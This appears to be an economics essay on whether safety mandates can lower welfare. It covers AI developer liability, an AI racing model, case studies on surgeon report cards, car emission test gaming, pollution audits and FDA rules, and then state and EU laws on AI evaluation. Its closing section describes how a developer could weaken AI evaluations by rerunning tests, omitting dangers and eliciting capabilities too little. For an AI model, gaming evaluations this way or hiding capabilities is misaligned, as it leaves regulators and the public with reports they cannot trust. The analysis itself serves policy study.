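Customers of a medical note-taking tool will pay for fewer errors, so its developer already makes some safety effort, which a floor could lead it to reduce. These customers have little reason to pay for protection against someone using the underlying model to attack a power grid. When harm falls entirely on strangers, a floor can reduce the developer's effort only if liability, reputation or its own concern has already led it to take precautions. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest for risks that the market already handles to some extent.

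The model also treats the two firms' efforts as interchangeable, so the specialist can, at a cost, make up for anything the developer leaves out. Laufer notes that a downstream company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If it cannot repair them either, a developer that neglects them has no lawful product to sell through that specialist, which gives the developer a reason to address them. This holds only if the regulator can detect the remaining weaknesses. If it checks only the parts of safety that the specialist can improve, the developer can neglect the rest.

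Finally, the specialist in the model can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an AI model to a particular use, can weaken a developer's safeguards, especially when anyone can download the AI model. A floor on the developer alone is therefore less reliable than it appears in the table, because the specialist may undo some of the developer's safety work.

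### A race in which firms copy success

The developer and the specialist earn money from the same product. Competing developers try to finish first, and each may skip precautions to get ahead. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a regulator should stop them.

In the main model, two firms race to complete W development rounds. Each round brings a modest benefit b, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. Firms that are level share the benefit or the prize. A safe firm pays a cost c in every round. An unsafe firm avoids this cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also risks being detected in each round and losing that round's benefit.

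Firms choose among three strategies. They can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

In a simulated population of 100 firms, each tends to imitate others that have earned more rather than calculate an optimal strategy. Occasionally, a firm tries something new at random. Han and colleagues work out how common each strategy is in the long run.

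### When safety needs enforcing

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, compared with a benefit of 4 per round. The safety cost and the detection penalty are then too small to affect the results.

Two safe firms each expect half the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe firms also expect half each, but they finish s times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Per round, safety is therefore better for the firms as a group if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

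p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe conduct spreads is a different matter. Consider a firm that is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, s times as fast and with probability 1 − p. Safe conduct does better on average, and tends to spread, only if

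p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Han and colleagues use these two boundaries to define three zones. In the innovation zone, the risk of a setback is below the first boundary, and firms choose to be unsafe, which is better for them as a group. When the risk is above the second boundary, safety is better and firms choose it without a rule. Between the two is the dilemma zone, where firms would be better off if all were safe but end up unsafe.

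If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the boundaries are at risks of 0.33 and 0.78. The table gives each firm's average payoff at three levels of risk, as a fraction of the prize per round of a safe race.

| Risk of a setback | All firms safe | All firms unsafe | Usual conduct without a rule | Effect of enforced safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Unsafe | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Unsafe | +0.2 |
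| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | Safe | None |

If the firms act safely, a rule is unnecessary. If they cut corners, the regulator cannot tell from their conduct whether to step in, because the risk may be 0.2, where a rule would be harmful, or 0.6, where the same rule would be valuable.

Relying on the average risk can also mislead a regulator. Suppose the regulator has to write the rule before firms settle into a pattern, and thinks that risks of 0.2 and 0.9 are equally likely. Enforced safety would lower payoffs by 0.1 if the risk is 0.2 and change nothing if it is 0.9, an expected loss of 0.05. Yet at the average risk of 0.55, enforced safety would add about 0.16, because the average is in the dilemma zone even though neither possible risk is. The expected loss arises because the regulator has to choose one rule for both risks, while imitation leads firms to the conduct that suits the actual risk.

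In this case, missing information makes a mandate worse than no regulation, but a regulator could foresee the loss by comparing outcomes instead of averaging the risk. The same comparison would show that a rule is worthwhile if the risk is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, since the average effect is then a gain of 0.05.

The rule also has to be one that firms obey. In an example from Han and colleagues, unsafe conduct still prevails at a risk of 0.6, even though an unsafe firm has a 50% chance of being detected in every round. Losing one round's benefit does little to deter a firm pursuing a prize worth thousands of times as much.

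### How long the race lasts

In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. If the same prize of 10,000 takes a million rounds to win, it is worth 0.01 per round, compared with a benefit of 4 per round, so firms gain little from speed. A firm that copies its rival's conduct also has many rounds in which to respond if the rival cuts corners. With a risk of 0.6, Han and colleagues find that unsafe conduct dominates in a short race but that safe and copying strategies take over in a long one. A safety mandate is therefore valuable in the short race but unnecessary in the long one.

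At lower risks, the same mandate can switch from helpful to harmful. In the examples, safety costs 1 per round, so two safe firms that split a benefit of 4 earn 1 each. Two undetected unsafe firms earn 2 each if they avoid a setback. If the risk of a setback is 0.4, they earn 1.2 each on average, so enforced safety would lower each firm's payoff by 0.2 per round. In a short race at that risk, however, enforced safety would raise the firms' payoffs slightly, from 0.45 to 0.5 on the table's scale.

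To choose correctly, a regulator would therefore need to know the risk, how much time firms save by cutting corners, and how far away the prize is. Han and colleagues note that experts disagree widely about how long major advances in AI will take. The model shows that this disagreement can lead to a misplaced rule, but not how often, because its risks and payoffs are invented.

### Letting firms bind themselves

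A voluntary agreement could avoid some of these errors by using what the firms know. A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models firms that choose between acting independently and making a binding agreement to be safe. Other firms or an institution punish those that break the agreement. The paper reports that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario it considers.

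The figures for a short race help explain why this can work. If an agreement takes effect only when both firms sign, both gain by signing at a risk of 0.6, because each earns 0.5 when both are safe and 0.3 when both are unsafe. A firm that signed and then cheated would earn 0.6 against a safe rival, so an expected penalty above 0.1 would deter it. At a risk of 0.2, neither firm signs, and each earns 0.6 instead of 0.5. The firms get the better outcome in both cases, although no regulator knows the risk. The voluntary version of Baron and Myerson's price schedule worked similarly, since only firms that gained from it joined.

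The agreement needs someone who can detect cheating. If rivals or inspectors rarely discover corner-cutting, the penalty has to be much larger. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, for example, it would have to exceed 1, twice what an honest firm earns.

### Harm outside the race

The case for leaving racing firms unregulated depends heavily on who suffers the setback. In Han and colleagues' main model, the unsafe firm does. They find that the boundaries for a short race stay the same when setbacks also affect the other racers. But they measure social welfare as the average benefit to the firms in the race, which leaves out everyone else.

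Suppose each setback also costs outsiders k times the prize. The firms' payoffs do not change, so they still cut corners at any risk below 0.78. But safety is now better for society when

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 2k)

If setbacks do no harm to outsiders, the boundary is at 0.33, as before. If the harm from each setback equals the value of the prize, the boundary drops to 0.11. At ten times the prize, it is below 0.02, so the innovation zone almost disappears for technologies that could do great damage to outsiders. At a risk of 0.2, where a safety rule lowered the firms' payoffs, the rule raises welfare once the harm to outsiders from each setback exceeds a third of the prize.

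The model also leaves out customers, who may gain if a useful technology arrives sooner. If their gains are proportional to the firms', including them does not move the boundary when k is zero, because it raises the value of safe and unsafe development by the same percentage. When outsiders are harmed, customers' gains offset part of that harm, so the boundary falls by less.

Voluntary agreements do not solve the problem of external harm. When the risk is 0.2 and a setback harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, each firm gains 0.1 if both stay unsafe, while outsiders lose 0.3 per firm. Neither firm therefore has a reason to sign. A compulsory rule would raise welfare here, even though it would leave every firm in the race worse off.

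## Evidence from hospitals, cars, medicines and pollution audits

The models show that a mandate can lower welfare, but they use invented numbers. It is harder to tell whether a real mandate has done so, because economists can't observe how the same market would have done without it. They have to estimate this, and their verdict depends on how good the estimate is.

### Estimating the outcome without the rule

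The simplest way to estimate a rule's effect is to compare a market before and after the rule, but other things change at the same time. In the early 1990s, for example, surgeons across the United States were extending heart bypass operations to healthier patients, so a trend towards healthier patients in one state would be weak evidence that the state's rules had caused it.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) dealt with this in *Is More Information Better?* by comparing states. New York and Pennsylvania had begun to publish report cards showing death rates for bypass surgery. The study used hospital spending on patients in the year before treatment as a rough measure of how ill they were. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7.0% for bypass patients in the two states and rose by 0.1% in the rest of the country. The difference of about 7 percentage points is an estimate of the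 report cards' effect. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without report cards.

A rule that covers every firm at once, such as a European Union regulation, leaves no comparison group. Economists can use older data to estimate what buyers want and what products cost to make, then simulate the market with and without the rule. They can also study a market after an agency lifts a rule, although agencies tend to lift rules where they expect the least harm. A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems, but governments seldom exempt firms from a safety rule at random.

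### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York published each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery from December 1990 and each surgeon's from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more than a database records. For example, two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one has a much worse case. A surgeon can therefore get a better score by turning away the sicker patient, without operating any better.

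Surgeons may select patients even if the adjustment is right on average. Dranove and colleagues explain that weaker surgeons probably do almost as well as the best ones with fairly healthy patients, so they can look like better surgeons by treating mostly those patients. A cautious surgeon may also fear that a few unlucky deaths would ruin their reputation, while a few lucky survivals would barely improve it. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

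In Polinsky and Shavell's disclosure model, firms could avoid bad news by not testing. The states scored every bypass operation, so surgeons did not have that option, but they could influence which patients counted towards the score.

Earlier studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care because fewer bypass patients died, but those studies counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.8 million elderly Americans who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Many such patients are candidates for a bypass, and since a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little control over which patients arrive. The table gives the estimated effects of the report cards within a year.

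| Patients | Outcome | Effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Deaths | Down 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points |
| Heart attack patients | Bypass operations | Up 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| Heart attack patients | Hospital spending | Up about 4% |
| Heart attack patients | Readmission with heart failure | Up 0.5 points |
| Heart attack patients | Deaths | Up 0.45 points (weak evidence) |

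The published score therefore improved while the patients it was supposed to protect did worse. All the additional operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before, and these patients gained little. Sicker patients did not get more bypasses, and they got fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. Their rate of readmission with heart failure, typically around 9%, rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than the rate for healthier patients.

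The report cards had one of their intended effects, as teaching hospitals, which the study uses as a stand-in for high-quality ones, took on a larger share of the severe cases. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards lowered welfare overall. They measure welfare by hospital spending and patients' health. Because spending rose and health worsened, they did not have to put a dollar value on health. For every thousand heart attack patients, the estimates imply about five extra readmissions with heart failure and, given average spending of about $19,000 a patient, about $740,000 of extra spending.

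This is evidence that a mandate was worse than no mandate, but only in the short run. The data cover at most the first four years, and the paper warns that weak surgeons might later give up bypass surgery while others invest in getting better. The result also comes from only two states. When the comparison group is limited to Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the rise in spending loses statistical significance, but the harm to sicker patients remains. The baseline also included some disclosure, since the federal government published cruder hospital death rates until 1992.

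A different report card might have avoided the problem. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its score by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of selection in those states, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. But these report cards used less detailed data and the researchers did not expect them to have much effect, so this is only weak evidence that a better rule was available.

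Later work suggests that the report cards also did some good. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a study by Chen and Meinecke found that providers selected patients and improved care when report cards were public. If the improvement lasts and the selection can be limited, report cards could raise welfare in the long run even if they lowered it in the short run.

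### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

Surgeons changed whom they treated. European carmakers, facing a limit on carbon dioxide, changed how their cars performed in the official test.

The EU announced the limit in 2007 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. A manufacturer's new cars may emit up to 130 grams per kilometre on average, plus 4.6 grams for every extra 100 kilograms of weight. The aim was to cut emissions by 18%. A manufacturer that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have had to pay about €1,280 for each car it sold.

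Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, finds that official emissions fell by 14% by 2011. Almost every manufacturer met its target before any part of the target became binding. But a regulator sees only the laboratory result, and a car's fuel use on the road is much closer to private information.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used records of 66 million visits to fuel stations in the Netherlands, mostly by drivers of company cars. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than their laboratory ratings indicated, and the gap was fairly stable. For 2014 models the gap averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would typically use more than 7.5. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel consumption since the policy began did not occur on the road.

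The test gave manufacturers many ways to do this. According to media and industry accounts, they taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. Manufacturers also paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests.

The same ratings had appeared on consumer labels for about a decade before the limit, when manufacturers gained less by cheating on them. The limit therefore made buyers' existing information less reliable. Reynaert and Sallee relate this to Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

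Buyers can gain from being deceived in this way. Without a limit, a manufacturer that exaggerates a car's fuel economy can charge more for it, and buyers lose. Under a strict limit, honest compliance is expensive and pushes buyers towards cars they like less. Cheating avoids much of that cost, and competition makes manufacturers pass part of the saving on through lower prices. Some buyers still choose the wrong car because they trust the rating, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations this loss is about a tenth as large as the gain from lower prices. People harmed by the emissions do not share in the gain, and the simulations' measure of buyers' surplus does not count the harm to them.

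### Was the limit worse than none?

Many countries changed their car taxes between 2007 and 2015, so Reynaert could not isolate the limit's effect by comparing those two years. He instead estimated buyers' preferences and manufacturers' costs from sales before the announcement, then simulated the market with and without the limit, holding the range of models fixed. He found that the limit reduced actual emissions by only about 5%.

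The table adapts Reynaert's figures for the limit as firms actually met it and for the same limit without gaming. It sets the loss to buyers and manufacturers in the first case at 100.

| | With gaming | Without gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in actual emissions | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Buyers and manufacturers | −100 | −170 |
| Less carbon dioxide | +11 | +27 |
| Less local pollution, congestion and accidents | +69 | +103 |
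| Fuel savings that buyers undervalue | +48 | +123 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +28 | +82 |

If we count only the benefit the EU was aiming for, the limit cost about nine times what it was worth. Including the other harm to outsiders still leaves a loss of 20. The total becomes positive only with the last row, which reflects Reynaert's estimate that people give too little attention to future fuel bills when they choose a car. If that is right, a more efficient car than they would have chosen makes them better off.

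Reynaert concludes that better enforcement would have made the policy improve welfare. On these figures, that holds only if the last row is counted. Without that row, strict enforcement would have doubled the loss, from 20 to 40, because honest compliance costs buyers and manufacturers more than the additional reduction in harm is worth. If buyers already weigh fuel costs correctly, the last row does not apply, so the limit was worse than no limit and gaming reduced the loss.

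The case that a better rule was available rests on the rule's design as well as its enforcement. In Reynaert's simulations, a limit with no allowance for weight would have cut actual emissions by 11%, because manufacturers would have shifted sales towards cleaner cars and relied less on gaming the test. Germany, whose manufacturers make heavier cars, lobbied for the allowance, while France and Italy opposed it. A European Parliament evaluation also blamed car-producing countries for failing to detect the gaming. The no-harm argument assumes a regulator that serves the public, but here national governments pursued the interests of their own industries.

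*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies three German carmakers that agreed to make their emission controls less effective. Breaking the rules together reduced the penalties each firm could expect. Buyers and carmakers gained, but the additional pollution lowered welfare by an estimated €0.73 to €2.51 billion. This loss is measured against the same rule without collusion, so it does not show that having no rule would have been better.

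### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The auditor depended on the plant for its fee and next year's business, much as Europe's test laboratories depended on carmakers.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed how plants' auditors were chosen and paid. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had a second team check some of their readings. They later paid these auditors more for accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

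Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Duflo and colleagues found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine particles that damage the lungs, but auditors reported that only 7% did.

These figures show that a clean report was weak evidence of compliance. Suppose every plant that auditors reported as over the limit really was. Then 93 of every 100 plants received a clean report, and 52 of those 93 were in violation. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would put the chance of a violation at 59%, and a clean audit should lower that only to 56%. The audits barely distinguished clean plants from dirty ones, even though the law required every plant to pay for a test.

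When the auditors' incentives changed, they reported more truthfully. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, although they faced the same legal limit as the other plants. A likely reason is that managers who could no longer buy a clean report expected trouble with the regulator.

The experiment has the strongest design of these studies because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But every plant still had to have an audit, so the results show only that the old mandate was worse than a better one. Testing whether it was also worse than no mandate would have required a third group with no audits. It may have been, since plants paid for reports that contained almost no information.

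The reform also needed a willing regulator. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes the state's pollution regulator as closely involved from the start, approving the changes and taking part in the study team. A regulator that prefers not to know how many plants break the law would have little reason to adopt the reform.

### Medicines that never reached the market

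Report cards, emission limits and audits all left the product on sale. A requirement for approval before sale can keep it off the market, either because the agency refuses it or because the maker decides that applying isn't worth the cost. The second kind of loss is hard to see because nobody has a list of the drugs that companies never developed.

In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked as claimed before selling it. Congress wanted to stop patients from wasting money on drugs that did not work. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compares the waste avoided on ineffective drugs with the benefits lost from effective ones.

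Peltzman counted an average of about 42 new chemical entities (drugs built on a new active molecule) introduced each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Fewer drugs need not mean lower welfare, since the missing ones might have been useless, so he estimated consumer surplus from what people paid for drugs, supplemented by experts' evaluations. He concluded that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the waste avoided, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

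If he was right, the amendments were worse than keeping only the older drug laws. His conclusion depends on two things that critics can reasonably doubt.

The amendments may not have caused the decline, since scientific opportunities may have been running out anyway. A comparison over time cannot easily separate the two explanations. Comparing the American and British drug industries can help, because companies in both countries drew on much the same science, but only the American market was subject to the amendments.

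Peltzman's other assumption is that spending on a drug shows what it is worth. But drugs are regulated because patients and doctors may be unable to tell whether they work, and people can go on buying a useless drug for years if they recover on their own. An admiring reviewer in Reason magazine expected at the time that the FDA's defenders would attack this assumption instead of the calculations. If buyers never learn that a drug is useless, Peltzman's method undercounts the waste that regulation prevents.

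Exit affected some companies more than others. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, find that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks in developing drugs, and that innovation became concentrated in large multinational firms. The models of hidden compliance costs predict this concentration if approval is more expensive for small firms, but a merger wave or more complex science could also produce it.

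Recent research gives Peltzman partial support. *Peltzman Revisited* examines changes after 2017 that made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. Market entry rose and prices fell. Easier copying discouraged the invention of new drugs, but consumers gained more from competition than they lost from reduced innovation. The same paper finds enormous net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. Because both changes replaced one form of approval with a quicker or cheaper one, they support the view that drug regulation could have been better, but don't show whether patients would be better off without it.

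### Medical devices under lighter rules

The FDA places medical devices in three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval, which costs a firm about $75 million on average, according to a survey of mostly young companies. Class II devices usually need only to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For most Class I devices, the maker only has to register its factory.

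Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies device types that the agency moved to a lower class, such as soft contact lenses (from III to II) and ventilator tubing (from II to I). He compares each with similar devices whose class did not change. Firms found the timing of the moves hard to predict, and the two groups followed similar trends beforehand.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
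|---|---|---|
| Patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, not statistically significant |
| New firms entering | Up 600%, from a very low level | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Fewer |

These results come from Rogers's preferred comparisons. The size of the fall in prices is the least certain, because the estimate covers only 15 types of device, which Rogers matched to medical procedures with the help of a language model. When he used matches made by professional medical coders instead, the fall was about 13%.

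For these devices, more firms entered the market when the FDA required less. Small companies and those with little experience of the FDA responded most, which suggests that the cost of approval had been keeping them out. This result runs against an old argument, made by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter among others, that approval attracts firms by giving buyers confidence, as a quality standard can in a lemons market.

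Rogers attributes the improvement in device safety after deregulation to liability. In the 1990s, a firm whose device had cleared a Class II review could often use the clearance as a defence in court. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that defence and was more exposed to lawsuits. Hospitalisations linked to these devices then fell by 61 to 71%, and patents became more likely to mention safety.

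Two further results fit this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which cannot escape a big claim through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. When the agency moved another group of devices in 2015, after courts had stopped accepting the defence for them, safety did not change. In Shavell's model, liability operates with or without a standard. Here the mandate appears to have weakened liability, so firms faced less pressure to be careful than they would have without the rule.

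Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, raises a serious problem with the injury figures in an earlier version of the paper. The FDA's database did not include manufacturers' reports until 1996, and many of the moves from Class II to Class I happened around then, so injuries reported before then are a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards. If the new reports raised injury counts more for the comparison devices, the deregulated devices would look safer than they were.

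In the current version, Rogers responds that for devices he can link to medical procedures, injuries per procedure fell much as the raw counts did. He also argues that if firms reported less once a device was in Class I, reports should have fallen after the 2015 move too, but they did not. This second argument addresses the worry about firms' behaviour better than the worry about the database, which had stopped changing by 2015.

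Fiedler also calls the effect on welfare murky. Rogers estimates a benefit of roughly $53 million a year for each type of device moved to a lower regulatory class, but this is a rough value for additional innovation and doesn't fully account for consumer surplus, profit and harm. An earlier research brief by Rogers put the possible benefit of moving down all 2,500 types of Class II device at up to $55 billion a year. That figure assumes the remaining devices would respond like those the agency chose to move down, which had few reported injuries.

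Rogers's results suggest that devices would not all respond alike. The longer a type of device had been on the market, the better its safety record after it moved to a lower class. He estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops making injuries more serious once a device is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the age is about 63. Makers of newer devices are still discovering how those devices can fail, so testing before sale may reveal dangers that neither the firm nor a court could have anticipated.

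A device moved to Class II still has to pass a review, so studying these moves compares a strict mandate with a milder one. Devices moved to Class I need no review, so they give unusually direct evidence of what happens in a market after a mandate is removed. For old, low-risk devices whose makers can pay for the harm they cause, this is reasonable evidence that review before sale was worse than no review.

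## Mandatory evaluation of AI models before release

The FDA can keep a new heart valve off the market until its maker produces clinical evidence. New York, Illinois, California and the European Union have passed laws about testing advanced AI models, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Most require the developer to explain how it tests and to report what it finds. Whether such a law is better than no law depends on how much the tests reveal and how people respond to the results.

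### Testing, reporting, auditing and approval

An evaluation law can require a developer to do up to four things: test the model, report the results, give an outside auditor access, and obtain approval before release.

The EU AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The evaluation must include attacking the model to find weaknesses, and developers must reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can demand documentation and, if that is not enough, access to the model for its own tests.

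American states leave more to the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

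The act lists no tests; the developer decides in its framework what to test for and which results would count as dangerous, and the law then requires it to follow that framework. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A bad result does not by itself bar the release, but releasing the model breaks the law if the developer promised in its framework to hold back such a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California's SB 53 requires identical frameworks and reports.

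The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same requirements and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must report whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe.

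CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the California bill became law on September 9, 2026. According to Senator McNerney's office, it takes effect on January 1 and sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would instead require large developers to hire licensed organisations of this kind as auditors.

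An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost a similar defence in court. Certification that grants immunity could therefore weaken civil liability, a safeguard that already operates without regulation.

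| Law | Test | Report | Independent audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Required | To authorities, on request | Not routine, but the Commission can run its own tests | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | As the developer's framework provides | Public summary | Not required | Not required |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Public summary | Not required | Not required |
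| Illinois act | As the developer's framework provides | Public summary | Yearly from 2028 | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not required |

### How a test can make people less careful

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and nobody can tell which without a test. A safe model adds 10 to welfare. A dangerous one subtracts 40, or 10 if its users take precautions, such as checking its work and limiting what it can access. Precautions themselves lower welfare by 1 per model, and users have to take them with every model because any might be dangerous.

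Without a mandate, users take precautions because expected welfare is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7.0 if they do and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.0 if they don't.

Now suppose a law requires a test that costs 0.5 per model, and models that fail stay off the market. If the test is fully reliable, users can stop taking precautions, and welfare rises to 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. If the test is uninformative and every model passes, welfare is 6.5 when users keep taking precautions. It drops to 4.5 when they trust the result and stop, because the precautions were working.

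Most tests fall somewhere in between. Let d be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and suppose for now that it never fails a safe one. Expected welfare is then

Users stay careful: 6.5 + 1.1d

Users relax: 4.5 + 4d

When users are careful, catching a dangerous model prevents harm of 10 and avoids precautions that cost 1. Since one model in ten is dangerous, these benefits average 1.1 per model tested. When users are relaxed, catching a dangerous model prevents harm of 40.

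| Dangerous models caught | Users stay careful | Users relax |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.50 | 4.50 |
| 30% | 6.83 | 5.70 |
| 50% | 7.05 | 6.50 |
| 70% | 7.27 | 7.30 |
| 100% | 7.60 | 8.50 |

If users stay careful, the mandate raises welfare above the no-mandate level of 7.0 when the test catches more than about 45% of dangerous models. If users relax, the test must catch more than 62.5%. Between these figures, the mandate raises welfare if users stay careful but lowers it if they relax.

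If users bore all the harm and knew the catch rate, they would keep taking precautions until it reached about 69%. False assurance would then do damage only if they overestimated the test. But if some of the harm falls on others, even well-informed users can stop taking precautions too early. Suppose users bear only half of the harm that precautions would prevent. They still take precautions when there is no test, but stop once a test catches more than about 36% of dangerous models. The mandate then lowers welfare at every catch rate below 62.5%, even though users know the catch rate.

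A test can also wrongly block safe models. If it catches every dangerous model but blocks one safe model in six, welfare falls from 8.5 to 7.0 and the mandate has no net benefit.

The 7.0 figure is also based on the assumption that no developer tests voluntarily. In the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, the New York State Senate (2026) acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but found that not all of them provide enough consistent information. Where developers already test, a mandate helps only if it improves on their tests. If it adds 0.2 per model in paperwork, it must raise the catch rate by about 18 percentage points when users are careful, or by 5 points when they have already relaxed.

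### When a dangerous model does more harm

Raising the harm makes a weak test more valuable if users stay careful, but less acceptable if they become less careful. The table shows the same calculation with ten times the harm, and then for harm that users' precautions can't reduce.

| Harm from a dangerous model | Harm with precautions | Welfare without mandate | Catch rate needed if users stay careful | Catch rate needed if users relax |
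|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 7.0 | 45% | 62.5% |
| 400 | 100 | −2.0 | 5% | 74% |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 400 | 400 | −31.0 | 1.25% | 1.25% |

When the harm is 400 and users stay careful, a test that catches one dangerous model in twenty is good enough to avoid lowering welfare, but if users relax, it has to catch almost three in four. Precautions prevent three quarters of the harm, so a test that replaces them has to prevent nearly as much.

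In the last two rows, users have no useful precautions to give up, so the mandate cannot make anyone less careful, and even a poor test is worthwhile.

The catastrophic risks in the American laws partly resemble this case. A hospital that uses a model to summarise doctors' notes cannot stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. But developers and governments do take precautions against such risks, such as restricting who uses a model and preparing defences. If a clean test result led them to take fewer precautions, the 74% figure would be a better guide than the 1.25%.

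When the harm is 400 and precautions are useful, the average model lowers welfare, so even banning all models would be better than no rule. The test would be better than a ban if it caught more than about 25% of dangerous models and users stayed careful.

All these figures assume that a model stays off the market if it fails the test. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the developer may only have to publish the bad result. Users would then avoid the model if the harm fell on them, but they might still use it if the harm fell on strangers. In that case, even a test that identified every dangerous model could prevent very little harm.

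### What an outsider may be unable to check

The catch rate depends on both the test and how the developer carries it out. Someone who reads only the published summary may be unable to check four things.

The New York and Illinois laws require developers to summarize the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks. If a framework omits a danger, the summary can omit it too. Readers can compare the two documents, but cannot learn from them about a worrying experiment that neither mentions.

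A developer can run a mandatory test several times and report only the best result. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models on each run, and the errors are independent. If the developer reports the best of three runs, the test catches only 0.8³, or 51%, of dangerous models. With five runs, it catches 33%. The published score can be genuine in each case. Three runs are enough to make a worthwhile mandate harmful if users trust the result, and five are enough even if users stay careful.

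The result of an evaluation depends on how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's capabilities. A model may fail at a dangerous task when asked plainly but succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more time. Suppose each serious, independent attempt has a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Ten attempts would reveal it 40% of the time, twenty 64% and fifty 92%. A developer that stopped after ten could honestly report that it found nothing. As with other disclosure duties, a developer that has to publish bad news has a reason to stop early.

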